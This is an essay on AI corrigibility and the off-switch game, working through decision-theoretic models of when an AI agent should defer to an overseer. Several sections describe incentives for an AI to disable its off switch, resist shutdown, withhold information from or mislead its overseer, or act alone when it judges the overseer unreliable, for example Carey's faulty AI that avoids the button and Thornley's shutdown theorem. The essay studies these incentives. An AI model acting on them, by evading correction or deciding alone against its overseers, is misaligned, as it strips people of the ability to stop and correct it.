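Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, ask what it means to treat someone as an expert. The usual answer, that we should adopt whatever probabilities the expert has, is too strict, because experts can be unsure how good their own judgment is, and anyone who allows for that possibility can't consistently copy all their opinions. A popular way of relaxing the rule is too weak, because it allows deference to an "expert" nobody would want placing bets for them, one who is certain to give only a 20 percent probability to whichever of two possibilities is true.

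Dorst and colleagues propose that trusting an expert means preferring to make any decision using the expert's probabilities rather than our own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. They prove that it is equivalent to a condition on our beliefs, which they call *Total Trust*. The condition requires that, for any quantity and threshold, if we learned only that the expert's estimate was at or above the threshold, our own estimate would be too. The same must hold for estimates at or below the threshold.

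In the running case, the quantity is the value of the deletion and the threshold is zero. If the agent trusts the overseer in this sense and learns that the overseer expects the deletion to do harm, the agent will also expect harm, or at least no benefit. If it learns that the overseer doesn't expect harm, it no longer has its own reason to hold back. An overseer who acts on their estimates reveals whether they expect harm when they stop the agent or let it continue.

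Suppose the overseer gives a 97 percent chance that the records are duplicates when they are, and a 30 percent chance when they are the only copies. An agent that knows this should become certain that the records are duplicates when it hears "97 percent", rather than adopt the overseer's number. It can still safely leave the decision to the overseer, who will approve every harmless deletion, because 97 percent is above the 5/6 threshold, and stop every harmful one, because 30 percent is below it. Waiting is therefore worth +9, the same as with an overseer who knew everything.

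This kind of trust can be limited to a subject. We may rely on a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. The essay *local trust* describes someone who is overconfident when she says she is 75 percent sure, yet we would do at least as well letting her choose between two options as choosing ourselves, whatever the payoffs.

The agent needs to check that the overseer's opinions are good enough for the decision at hand. If the overseer were never more than 80 percent sure that records were duplicates, they would stop every deletion, and an agent that waited for them would lose its expected gain of 4. Such an overseer could be wiser than the agent about most things and still be too unsure about duplicates to help with this decision.

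### The shared aim is a premise

Someone with power of attorney, in Dorst and colleagues' sense, decides for us using their own probabilities but *our* values. The off-switch game also assumes that the two sides want the same thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the robot pursues the person's good "by design", and Benavoli and colleagues make it their first principle that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. Benavoli and colleagues also find that the person has no incentive to lie to the robot, which makes sense when a better-informed robot can only serve that person better. These results show what an AI has reason to want if it shares our aims, but not that it will share them.

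Suppose the hospital had instead built an agent that earns +10 for every batch it clears, whatever the batch contains. Deleting at once is now worth 10 to the agent, while waiting for the perfectly informed overseer is worth 9, because the overseer stops it one time in ten. The overseer knows as much as before and would prevent the same losses, but the agent now has a reason to disconnect the button. It can still learn from a stop that the records are the only copies, but that information doesn't affect its reward.

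The agent's aims don't have to match the overseer's perfectly, though. Let x be the value the agent places on destroying the only copies, where the overseer's value is −50. Deleting at once is worth 9 + 0.1x to the agent, and waiting is worth 9, so waiting is better whenever x is below zero. The agent can therefore care far less about patients' histories than the overseer does, as long as it would rather keep the only copies than delete them. But the less it cares, the less it wants the button. At x = −1, waiting gains it only 0.1, which a trivial delay would outweigh.

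This bears on a dispute about whether AI systems will resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses Thornley's theorem that an agent that meets six conditions, and prefers what it expects to get if it stays on, will reliably prevent people from pressing its shutdown button. The paper replies with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog wants to eat it, but once its owner says "drop it", the dog would rather drop it. A shutdown request can change an agent's preference in the same way, because of what the request reveals. The paper adds that an agent needn't be fully aligned for this to work, and that anyone who expects it to ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe has to explain why it would care so little.

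That reply concerns an agent that has already received the request. The value-of-information argument extends it to the earlier period, when nobody has objected and the agent could still quietly disable the button. If the agent compares only +4 for staying on with 0 for being stopped, it has the motive that Thornley describes. If it also considers *when* the overseer would stop it, leaving the button alone is worth +9. The paper is right that a small amount of concern for people can make a large difference here, but neither the dog example nor the theorem shows whether training produces even that much.

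The same figures show why an agent that welcomes interruption would want to keep its overseer informed. Suppose the agent describes the batch as "temporary files", and the overseer, who would have recognised the patients' names, approves it without checking it. The button still works, but the value of waiting has fallen from +9 back to +4. *The Veto Variable* distinguishes overseers who hold back because they have seen what an AI is doing from those who do so because the AI has obscured it. The maintenance agent gains nothing from the second kind of approval, which provides no information about whether the records are safe to delete.

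## When each side knows something the other does not

In arguing for waiting, we have assumed that the AI has nothing useful to tell the overseer. That assumption fails in the earlier variation where the overseer learns that the backup server lost its files, but only the maintenance agent knows that it wrote a fresh copy of the records this morning. If the agent waits without mentioning the copy, the overseer will stop a deletion worth +10. The agent can predict this *misleading stop*, meaning a stop that prevents a good action. Does it still have a reason to wait?

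Garber and colleagues devised the partially observable off-switch game, in which an AI and a human each observe part of the situation. As in the original off-switch game, the AI can act, switch itself off or wait. Both sides share a single payoff and know the rules and the odds, and waiting does not itself reduce the payoff. Garber and colleagues look for the *optimal policy pair*, the rules of behaviour (one for each side) that together produce the highest expected payoff. Each rule can depend only on what that side observes.

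### Deferring to whoever knows more

The paper's Proposition 4.3 gives an exact form to the advice "defer to those who know more." As before, the AI's observations are redundant if they add nothing about the state of the world to what the human observes, written Oᴬ ⊥ S | Oᴴ, where S is the state and Oᴬ and Oᴴ are what the AI and the human observe. When this holds, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI always waits, and when the human's observations are redundant instead, there is one in which the AI never waits.

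This holds even if neither side knows the whole truth. An overseer who has read the agent's logs and also heard an unconfirmed rumour about a failed backup may be unsure whether the records are duplicates, but the agent still loses nothing by leaving the decision to them. If a deletion is certain to be harmless, acting at once does just as well, so the proposition doesn't imply that waiting is always better.

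In the proof, the AI is first given a perfect copy of the human's observations. Both sides then know the same things, so the human can make any decision the AI could have made, and the AI may as well always wait. The real AI has at best a blurred version of that copy, and blurring cannot raise the best achievable payoff. But if the AI always waits, blurring doesn't lower the payoff either, because the human makes every decision and sees what she saw before.

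### The File Deletion Game

The proposition covers the two extremes. For the cases in between, Garber and colleagues use an example in which a user wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has some code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. Only the AI knows which kind it has. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

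| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer system merely fails to delete the files.

If the AI always waits, the user has to decide from the version number alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = +2, so she approves. The code therefore runs only in the bottom row, and the average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

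The AI can do better by running legacy code immediately and waiting only when it has modern code. The user still stops modern code on version 1.0 and approves it on version 2.0, so the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. These two policies are the only optimal pair.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The AI decides everything from the code type | 1/2 |
| The AI always waits | 1 |
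| The AI runs legacy code at once and waits with modern code | 7/4 |
| They pool what they know | 2 |

Waiting does so badly with legacy code because the user stops the code on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and approves it on version 2.0, where it fails. Waiting is worth −1/2 on average, while running the code at once is worth +1. Even switching itself off would be better for the AI than waiting for her decision.

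Yet the user is perfectly rational. She draws the right conclusion from the version number, and she could not work out what kind of code the AI has by being more careful. In the original off-switch game, a rational human always makes the right decision because she also knows what the action is worth. Here its worth depends on both the version number and the kind of code, and she knows only the version number. If the AI always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its waiting.

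Even under its best policy, the AI loses 1 when it runs legacy code on version 2.0. The user would have prevented this if she had known about the code. That loss accounts for the whole difference between 7/4 and 2.

### Why better information can reduce deference

When both sides play optimally, giving either one more information never lowers the expected payoff. Garber and colleagues derive this from an earlier theorem about games with common interests, and it is a two-party counterpart of Good's result about free evidence. But a better-informed human doesn't always give the AI more reason to wait.

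In another version of the game, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the AI has code of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the user can see only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. She stops the code if it starts with 1, because the four payoffs in those rows add up to −3, and approves it if it starts with 2. The AI should therefore wait with either kind of code. With code A, for instance, the average payoff is 3/3 = 1 for waiting and (1 − 2 + 3)/3 = 2/3 for running it at once.

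Now suppose she can see the full version number. She should start approving the code on version 1.1, where it is worth +1/2 on average. She now judges code B perfectly but code A worse than before, because she approves code A on version 1.1, where it fails, and still stops it on version 1.0, where it works. Waiting with code A is now worth 1/3 instead of 1, so the AI runs code A without asking. The overall payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, even though the AI waits half as often.

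Keeping the AI ignorant can also backfire by making it defer less. Suppose an AI must decide whether to try to fix all the bugs in someone's code. This always helps a novice. It harms an expert's code if there are few bugs (−4) or some bugs (−1), and helps if there are many (+2). Only the programmer knows whether she is an expert. An AI that can count the bugs waits for her decision unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", the two cases average out to a small benefit for an expert, so it goes ahead in both without asking, even though this harms an expert's code when there are only some bugs.

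These examples don't depend on the human inferring anything from the AI's choice to wait. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who never makes such inferences, and find that informing that person can even lower the payoff. This is probably closer to how busy people behave. In their example, a user who can tell three situations apart gets an average payoff of 1/3, while a user who can recognise only the worst of them gets 1/2. The better-informed user vetoes the action in the middle situation because it is bad there on average. But the AI could have ruled out the bad half of those cases itself, and her veto also blocks the good half. An AI that wanted only to help her would therefore have some reason to withhold information from her.

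### What communication changes

All of this happens because the two sides can't talk. If the AI can tell the user everything it has observed, its own observations become redundant, and by Proposition 4.3 it can always wait. In the File Deletion Game it only has to say "this is legacy code". The user then approves it on version 1.0 and stops it on version 2.0, and the average payoff reaches 2.

The payoff would also reach 2 if the user told the AI her version number and let it decide, so the model gives no reason to prefer either arrangement. In practice, there is good reason to leave the decision with the user, because someone can then stop the AI if something else has gone wrong.

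When communication is limited, improving it slightly can change an AI from always waiting for the human to hardly ever waiting. Garber and colleagues describe an AI that can distinguish three situations, two of them rare. If it can't send messages, it should always wait. If it can choose between two messages, it can do best by waiting only in the rare situations, using a different message for each, and acting alone in the common one. With three messages, it can label every situation and always wait again. With the payoffs as printed, the AI with two messages does equally well if it always waits and reuses one of them for the common situation. Raising one payoff by half breaks the tie and gives the intended result. Reducing the number of messages the *human* can send may also make the AI wait less.

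People and AI systems often can't tell each other everything they know. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) gives the example of an AI shopping agent. The customer can't fully describe her preferences, and the agent can't summarise everything it has learned about market trends in a form she can use. But an agent may not need to share everything. The maintenance agent's logs might run to thousands of lines, of which only "I made a fresh copy this morning" would change the overseer's decision.

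If an AI and a human have no good way to talk, even a well-meaning AI may communicate through actions that make things worse. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that an assistant with exactly the human's goals must sometimes choose an action that hides information from her, even though an otherwise equivalent action would not, because the choice of action tells her something more important. The paper also finds that an assistant may obstruct her view to learn her preferences from how she reacts, though this second motive disappears if she can tell the assistant what she wants.

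### A warning that nobody acts on

A warning helps only if the overseer treats it as one. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) models a situation in which only the human knows how much she values each outcome and only the AI knows how good its proposed action is. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a top shelf with a fast, long reach. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that the movement will probably topple the stack into the aisle. The floor operator can't see this.

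The grasp is worth +430 if the rack is sound and −840 if the bracket is faulty. The operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the bracket is faulty, so she values the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. Intervening would be justified only if that probability exceeded 430/1,270, or about 34 percent.

The robot can go ahead or ask her to review the grasp, which uses time and attention worth 100. If she treats its request as routine, she will stick with her estimate of +49 and let it proceed. The robot can predict that asking would lose 100 and change nothing, so it goes ahead with a grasp it knows is dangerous. The accident happens even though both want the same outcome and the robot knows how to avoid it.

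The remedy is a shared understanding that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A request then raises the operator's probability of a hazard from 30 to 100 percent. The value of the grasp falls from +49 to −840, so she stops it. Tong calls this a *credible* request.

The robot is also unsure of its operator's values. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she has the values above, and otherwise she would want the grasp even with a faulty bracket. The credible arrangement gains 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average compared with never asking. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that she would want to stop a hazardous grasp is above 100/840, or about 12 percent. Her initial estimate of the hazard no longer affects whether the robot should ask, because she learns from the request that the hazard is real.

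This works only if the robot doesn't ask when the rack is sound. If it asked before every grasp, a request would leave the operator's estimate at 30 percent, and she would let every grasp proceed. Something like this may already happen with coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the approvals needn't be mistakes. But users could easily click through a serious warning that looks like the other prompts.

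The operator might also learn from experience. In Tong's example, a hazardous grasp has a 90 percent chance of dropping an item or toppling the stack. This never happens with a sound rack, so one accident will usually teach her. The robot can also teach her by asking whenever it finds a hazard, even if she ignores the first request. Each request costs 100, but if she realises by the next round what the requests mean, she can prevent later accidents, though not the first.

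The robot's problem is partly that it has so few options. Tong takes them from *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), where an AI can only act or ask, and nobody can override it once it acts. If the robot could also decline the grasp, as the AI can in Garber and colleagues' game, it could leave the item on the shelf without persuading anyone, though it would occasionally disappoint an operator who wanted the item anyway.

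So an AI that is free to do nothing can handle private *bad* news fairly easily. Private *good* news is harder to handle because declining to act would waste it. The maintenance agent with its fresh copy and the AI with legacy code both know that their action is better than it looks, so they, unlike an AI with bad news, have a motive to get around the overseer.

### Disclosing the fact and leaving the decision open

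An AI in that position should usually say what it knows and then wait. If the maintenance agent tells the overseer, "I copied these records to another server this morning," the overseer can check the copy, then approve the deletion or stop it if the copy is corrupted. The decision then uses what both of them know, which it wouldn't if the agent acted alone or waited in silence.

A bare request for approval isn't enough. Grigorev hadn't noticed that his agent had swapped the state file when he approved the command that destroyed the course platform. A sentence stating which file the command would use, and therefore what it would delete, might have prevented this. A request that gives its reason also depends less on the kind of understanding that Tong's operator needs. For example, even someone who has ignored every previous request would be alarmed to read "The bracket under this item has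 partly collapsed."

Disclosure has drawbacks that sometimes outweigh its benefits. With legacy code, telling the user and waiting is worth 3/2 on average, compared with 1 for running the code at once. If the message and the delay reduce that value by more than 1/2, the AI should run the code. The case for acting alone is also strong when the overseer has no relevant information to add, or when nobody can respond before serious harm occurs. Tong's robot should also go ahead if it is nearly certain that the operator wouldn't want to stop the grasp.

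Overman and Bayati show that if the two sides' incentives are linked in a particular way and asking is a burden, no move towards autonomy that benefits the AI can make the human worse off. They treat these conditions as ones designers must build into the system rather than take for granted. They also trained two language models, one playing the AI and one the human, on tasks such as managing access to a smart lock. The models learned to ask and to intervene mainly at risky points, and safety violations fell.

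These results support a narrow kind of independence. In the partially observable off-switch game, acting at once includes disabling the off switch, which does no further damage because the game ends after one decision. A real AI could run harmless legacy code without asking and leave the stop button working. The File Deletion Game does not justify disabling the button for later decisions, when the user may know more.

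The results also depend on both sides following an optimal pair of policies. Garber and colleagues prove that finding such a pair is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. A user is unlikely to have worked out what it means when her AI waits, and an AI that assumes she has may misjudge what she will do.

The most important thing the models leave out is doubt about the AI's aims. In these models, the AI and the human want the same thing, so an AI that acts alone can be wrong only about the facts. Garber and colleagues caution that a payoff function may leave out part of what people want, in which case avoiding shutdown to maximise it could be bad. *The Veto Variable* also cites Ryan Carey's point that an AI with a wrong prior about the human's values can resist correction even inside a framework designed to make it defer.

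Even a small doubt about the AI's aims can outweigh the benefit of letting it act alone. In the File Deletion Game, letting the AI act alone raises the average payoff by 3/4 compared with having it always wait. But if there is a 1 percent chance that the AI has bad aims and would do damage worth 100, the expected loss is 1. That is more than the gain, so the user should not let the AI act alone. An AI with bad aims might also lie about its code, but a user who keeps the final decision can check the claim before she approves anything.

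One response is to have the AI wait regardless of who knows what. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an AI that ranks deference first, followed by keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last of all, doing its task. Since no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to defer, the AI always waits, and the reversals that Garber and colleagues found don't occur. In the File Deletion Game without messages, always waiting lowers the average payoff by 3/4. But Nayebi's AI can also send messages, which have to be true, so it could tell the user that the code is legacy, wait for her answer and get the full payoff of 2.

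Nayebi also proves that an AI can defer perfectly and still do more harm than good, because a person may approve something harmful. The guarantee that this AI will benefit people on average therefore assumes, among other things, that its overseer will stop it whenever stopping looks better given the information she has.

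## When the overseer errs or the AI misjudges the overseer

Waiting was worth +9 to the maintenance agent because its overseer never pressed the wrong button. Real overseers will sometimes stop a harmless deletion or approve a harmful one. The agent would do better to decide alone if its overseer made these mistakes often enough.

### How much error deference can bear

Let G be the expected gain from cases where the action turns out well (their probability times the average benefit), and let L be the expected loss from cases where it turns out badly. In the running case, G is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and L is 0.1 × 50 = 5. Suppose the overseer gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whether the deletion is harmless or harmful.

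Acting at once is worth G − L. Waiting secures the gain only when the overseer is right and suffers the loss only when the overseer is wrong, so it is worth (1 − e)G − eL. The difference is

waiting − acting = L − e(G + L)

When acting looks better than stopping, the agent should wait if the overseer's error rate e is below L/(G + L). In the running case, the limit is 5/14, or about 36 percent. An overseer who is wrong a third of the time is still worth waiting for, because a mistaken stop forgoes only 10 while a correct one saves 50. If the agent can use the slow archive, which is worth +7.1, waiting is better only if the overseer's error rate is below 14 percent.

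If stopping looks better than acting, the agent should compare waiting with stopping instead, and the limit on the overseer's error rate becomes G/(G + L). In either case the limit can't exceed one half, so an overseer who does no better than a coin toss is never worth waiting for.

The same limit follows from the earlier calculation for a single stop. There, a stop outweighed the agent's evidence if the overseer was at least 1.8 times as likely to stop a harmful deletion as a harmless one. An overseer with error rate e stops harmful deletions with probability 1 − e and harmless ones with probability e. The ratio (1 − e)/e equals 1.8 when e is 1/2.8, or about 36 percent. The two calculations must agree because waiting and acting lead to different results only when the overseer says stop.

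An overseer may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula that works for any pair of error rates. It needs only the probability that the act is good, its average benefit and average loss, and the chance of a correct verdict in good cases and in bad ones. If the overseer catches every harmful deletion but also stops half the harmless ones, waiting is worth 4.5, barely more than acting. If the overseer approves every harmless deletion but misses half the harmful ones, waiting is worth 6.5. At least with these payoffs, the agent should therefore prefer a somewhat careless overseer to a very cautious one.

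### Misleading signals and the hotel

The tolerance can be much lower. Neth returns to the assistant Rob, who is 90 percent sure that Alice wants an expensive hotel, and supposes there is a small chance that her answer misrepresents what she wants.

| | G | L | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance agent | 9 | 5 | 36% |
| Hotel worth −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Hotel worth −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |

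In the last case, if Alice's signal is wrong more than about 1.2 percent of the time, Rob does better to book without asking her. This is because a booking Alice dislikes is on average only 5 points worse than no booking, while a mistaken refusal loses an average of 45 points.

Errors could easily reach a rate of 1.2 percent. Neth suggests that a noisy channel might turn "yes" into "no", and that people also lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves and sometimes for strategic reasons. Reducing the noise wouldn't fix the lying. Designers could try to build an AI that ignores the possibility of misleading signals, but Neth doubts this would work, because an AI so naive about people would do badly at many of the tasks we want it for. And unless Alice is perfectly reliable, asking her isn't worthwhile once Rob is confident enough.

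The example shows something odd about judging deference by how often it fails. With an error rate of 2 percent, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth about 39.7, so Rob skips the question. Alice has reason to worry about this only if Rob's beliefs are unsound.

### Theorem 2 and the toddler in the car

A single error rate treats all mistakes alike, but people are more likely to misjudge a close call than an obvious disaster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this with a person who is "noisily rational". The probability that she lets the robot proceed rises smoothly with U, the value of its act to her, from almost 0 for terrible acts through one half at U = 0 to almost 1 for excellent ones. They also assume that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their Theorem 2 then gives the robot's gain from waiting:

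Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

π(U) is the probability that the person lets the act proceed, and π′(U) is its slope, which measures how much more willing she becomes as the act gets slightly better. C is the event that she corrects the robot by overriding what it would have done on its own. If μ is positive, she does this by switching it off.

The second term, |μ| Pr(C), is the expected loss if corrections came at random, like the power cuts considered earlier. The first term is the gain from her corrections not being random. It grows with her sensitivity to the act's value and with the robot's uncertainty, since her judgment is more useful when the robot is less sure of that value. Waiting is worthwhile only if the first term exceeds the second.

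For example, suppose a robot's belief about an act's value has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, so it thinks the act is about 84 percent likely to be good. A flawless person would switch it off 16 percent of the time. Switching it off that often at random would lose 1.6 on average, but her judgment adds 2.4, so the robot gains 0.8 by waiting for her decision. Now suppose she misjudges the act's value by a random error with a standard deviation of 10. She then switches the robot off 24 percent of the time. Doing so at random would lose 2.4, and her judgment adds only 2.2, so the robot does slightly better to go ahead without waiting.

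An autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool is the extreme case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be reckless to give the toddler a prominent off switch. The car is confident that driving on is right, so μ is high and σ is low. The toddler's wish to press a red button has almost nothing to do with the quality of the driving, so the slope is close to zero and the switch has only a downside. They add that the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning, so the same argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

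The model overestimates adults in one respect, because it implies that they rarely err when a lot is at stake. A person reviewing a long plan may well miss a disastrous step in the middle and approve the plan, even though she would hate the result.

### An AI with no doubts

Under Corollary 1 of the same paper, if a robot is certain what its act is worth, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. The threshold gives the same result. If the robot is sure the act is good, L is zero, so the highest tolerable error rate is also zero. The robot is then indifferent between waiting and acting if the overseer is perfect, and otherwise expects to lose something by waiting.

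The corollary applies only to an AI that is certain what its action is worth, not to every AI that is certain of its *goal*. The maintenance agent is sure what the hospital wants but unsure what this deletion is worth, so it can tolerate an overseer who errs up to 36 percent of the time.

Benavoli and colleagues reach matching results in their signalling game. A person first sends the robot a set of choices that reveal her tastes, and the robot then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer.

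| | The person never errs | The person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is certain | Deferring is as good as anything else | Deferring is never best |
| The robot is uncertain | Deferring is always best | It depends on the amounts |

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned someone's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty, using any of three methods, did defer, with similar results. The researchers conclude that we shouldn't build AI systems on models that give no measure of uncertainty. They also note that a robot that is certain refuses to defer whether or not it is right.

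### When asking is expensive

Asking also takes the overseer's time and attention. If these are worth c, the agent should wait only if e is below (L − c)/(G + L). Setting c to 0.5 lowers the limit in the running case from 36 to 32 percent. In the confident version of the hotel case, the same c cancels the whole gain from asking, so Rob should not ask Alice even if she never errs. Benavoli and colleagues also find that whenever c is above zero, a robot that has no uncertainty stops deferring to a perfect overseer. They advise people who want a working off switch not to penalise the robot for sending messages.

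Tong separates the burden of being asked from the burden of stepping in. The warehouse robot needed only a 12 percent chance that its operator would want to halt a dangerous grasp, but that figure assumed halting took no effort. If halting took effort worth 200, the robot would need a chance of about 16 percent.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, point out that people find long plans much harder to judge than single steps, so an AI has more reason to disregard their verdicts on long plans. The AI could instead ask about one small step at a time, but the number of questions, and so the burden on the overseer, would grow with the length of the job. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would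 be practically useless. An AI that weighs the owner's time will therefore sometimes act on an uncertain judgment without asking. A commenter on the post doubts that people can reliably judge even small steps, since nobody can tell from the individual bits sent over an internet connection what the whole message will do.

Freedman and Gleave find another problem when the game lasts many rounds. Suppose an AI has 100 rounds and two possible acts, one worth −1 each time and the other +1. It proposes the bad act, and the person tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it should obey, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on, drop the bad act and propose the other one. The person could reply only "go ahead" or "shut down", and the AI reasonably suspects that she would have chosen something in between. Adding a third reply, "wait", solves this, because a perfectly rational person who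 could say "wait" but still says "shut down" must think that nothing else the AI could propose is worth doing.

They take some comfort from how these agents fail. In their examples, an agent that refuses to shut down typically pauses or does something cautious, and is unlikely to carry out the proposal that prompted the stop. That comfort depends on the agent having roughly correct beliefs about what people want. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

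### Obedience to imperfect people

In the off-switch game, the person makes only one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. One robot obeys every order, while another treats each order as evidence of what the person values and then does whatever looks best on its current estimate of those values.

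A robot that reasons perfectly from a correct model, and follows an order only when doing so looks best, does at least as well on average as one that obeys blindly. It does better whenever the person giving orders is less than fully rational, but only by sometimes disobeying. Over time, it comes to follow orders only when they are right. If the person is more erratic, the robot can eventually gain more over blind obedience, though it learns from her more slowly.

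This all assumes the robot has the right model of the person, and Milli and colleagues test what happens when it doesn't. In their simulations, the robot chooses among ten actions with ten features each. If its model includes extra features that the person doesn't care about, the robot is more obedient than it should be but still outperforms a blindly obedient one. It is less obedient than it should be, and can do worse than the blindly obedient robot, when its model lacks features she does care about.

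Suppose the agent's model of the hospital's interests includes storage space and retrieval speed but leaves out the legal duty to keep certain records. An order to keep a batch of old, bulky, rarely used files helps with neither space nor speed, so the agent attributes it to human error. Each time the overseer tells the agent something it has no way to represent, it becomes more confident that she is unreliable.

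Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to check its own model. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten orders in their experiment, and compares each order with what its own method would have done after receiving it. The simple learning method they recommend should agree with almost any first order. If it often disagrees, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. Their long-term aim is a robot that decides intelligently when to obey, but they think robots should err on the side of obedience until then.

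### Errors in the AI's picture of people

A check of this kind can fail along with the rest of the AI. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines an AI that cannot tell a better action from a worse one and files both under the same heading. It watches people repeatedly choose the better action, concludes that it predicts them perfectly, and then performs the worse one for ever. If the better action was shutting down, the check has certified an AI that won't. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an AI learns what someone wants from what they do.)

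Carey's main example is a programming mistake. An AI chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person knows what the risky path is worth and advises the AI. But one AI in ten has a sign error that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. This AI rates the risky path above the safe one in either case, so nothing the person tells it about the path can change its choice. In 5 percent of cases, the AI is faulty and the risky path is worth −50. Even if the AI takes the better path in every other case, the average result is about −1.

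A shutdown button helps only if the AI is forced to obey it. Otherwise, the AI treats the shutdown order as one more piece of evidence on a question it considers settled. With forced obedience, the person can recommend the safe path and shut down any AI that takes the other one, which yields 0.9 on average. But the faulty AI will avoid the button if it can find a way, because people occasionally press buttons by mistake and, by its estimate, running that risk has no benefit.

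Carey tries to repair this by rewarding the AI for shutting down. A large reward makes even the sound AIs shut themselves down, so nobody gains anything. A reward that exactly compensates the AI for what it expected to earn works if avoiding the button lowers the AI's total reward by 0.01, but fails if avoiding it raises the total by 0.01.

An AI can also misunderstand a correction because it has the wrong idea of why people act. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the shape the person wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape could take the next block equally well at the side or on top. The robot assumes that she picks at random among the moves that suit her goal, as if she were building alone. It therefore treats a block at the side as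 only twice as likely if she wants the first shape as if she wants the other. A robot that began 70 percent sure she wanted the other shape is still 54 percent sure after she places a block at the side, and it finishes the wrong shape.

If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move she makes will correct it, however rational it takes her to be. The robot can fix this by assuming that she also chooses her moves to tell it something. She would then have no reason to put a block at the side if she wanted the other shape, since a block on top would have made that clear, so her move shows the robot which shape she wants, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove this for a limited class of tasks. Their result suggests that an AI should read a stop as a message to it, as people often intend, and not merely as behaviour to be explained.

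### Why confident error is the worst case

The AI calculates the error limit from its own beliefs, so overconfidence can make the limit too low. If the maintenance agent is 99 percent sure that the records are duplicates, it tolerates an overseer error rate of only 4.8 percent. At 99.9 percent, the limit is 0.5 percent. Suppose the agent has no good reason for such confidence, and only nine batches in ten contain nothing but copies. An overseer with a 5 percent error rate would then raise the average result from 4 to 8.3, but the agent refuses to wait for her because it thinks she will mostly interrupt good deletions.

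An AI that is confident in a mistaken belief loses its reason to defer just when it most needs correcting. Unlike an AI that is mistaken but unsure, it won't ask, and it can explain away whatever it hears. In a comment on the post, Gleave gives the example of an AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. If you plead for chocolate, it may conclude that you are biased against admitting your plain tastes.

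Misjudging the overseer has a similar effect. If the agent has sound beliefs about the records but thinks an overseer who errs 5 percent of the time errs 40 percent of the time, it deletes at once and gives up 4.3 on average. If it makes the opposite mistake, it loses only 0.6. With these payoffs, excessive trust is much the safer mistake. But an overconfident AI will think that every case is like the hotel, where excessive trust is the worse mistake because Rob can lose at most 0.5 by ignoring Alice and far more by obeying her if she is unreliable.

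### Whether an AI should defer to unreliable overseers

One might reply that none of this is a defect. If Alice's answers are unreliable and Rob has good evidence about what she wants, then Rob shouldn't always defer, any more than the car should defer to the toddler. Milli and colleagues' results support this reply. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* likewise requires an AI to shut down on request only in specified circumstances, and focuses mainly on those in which the AI's actions would lead to catastrophe.

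Neth accepts that Rob is rational not to defer, and that this looks fine from the outside if Rob starts with reasonable beliefs. But it looks terrible if Rob doesn't. The off-switch game was attractive because writing down what people want is very hard, and an AI that always defers doesn't need us to get that right. Once overseers can err, whether the AI defers depends on its *prior*, the probabilities it starts with, and those are presumably just as hard to get right. Neth adapts an example of Russell's in which an AI has a plan to stop climate change that will permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough that we would approve, and slightly doubtful that our answer would be accurate, it goes ahead without asking.

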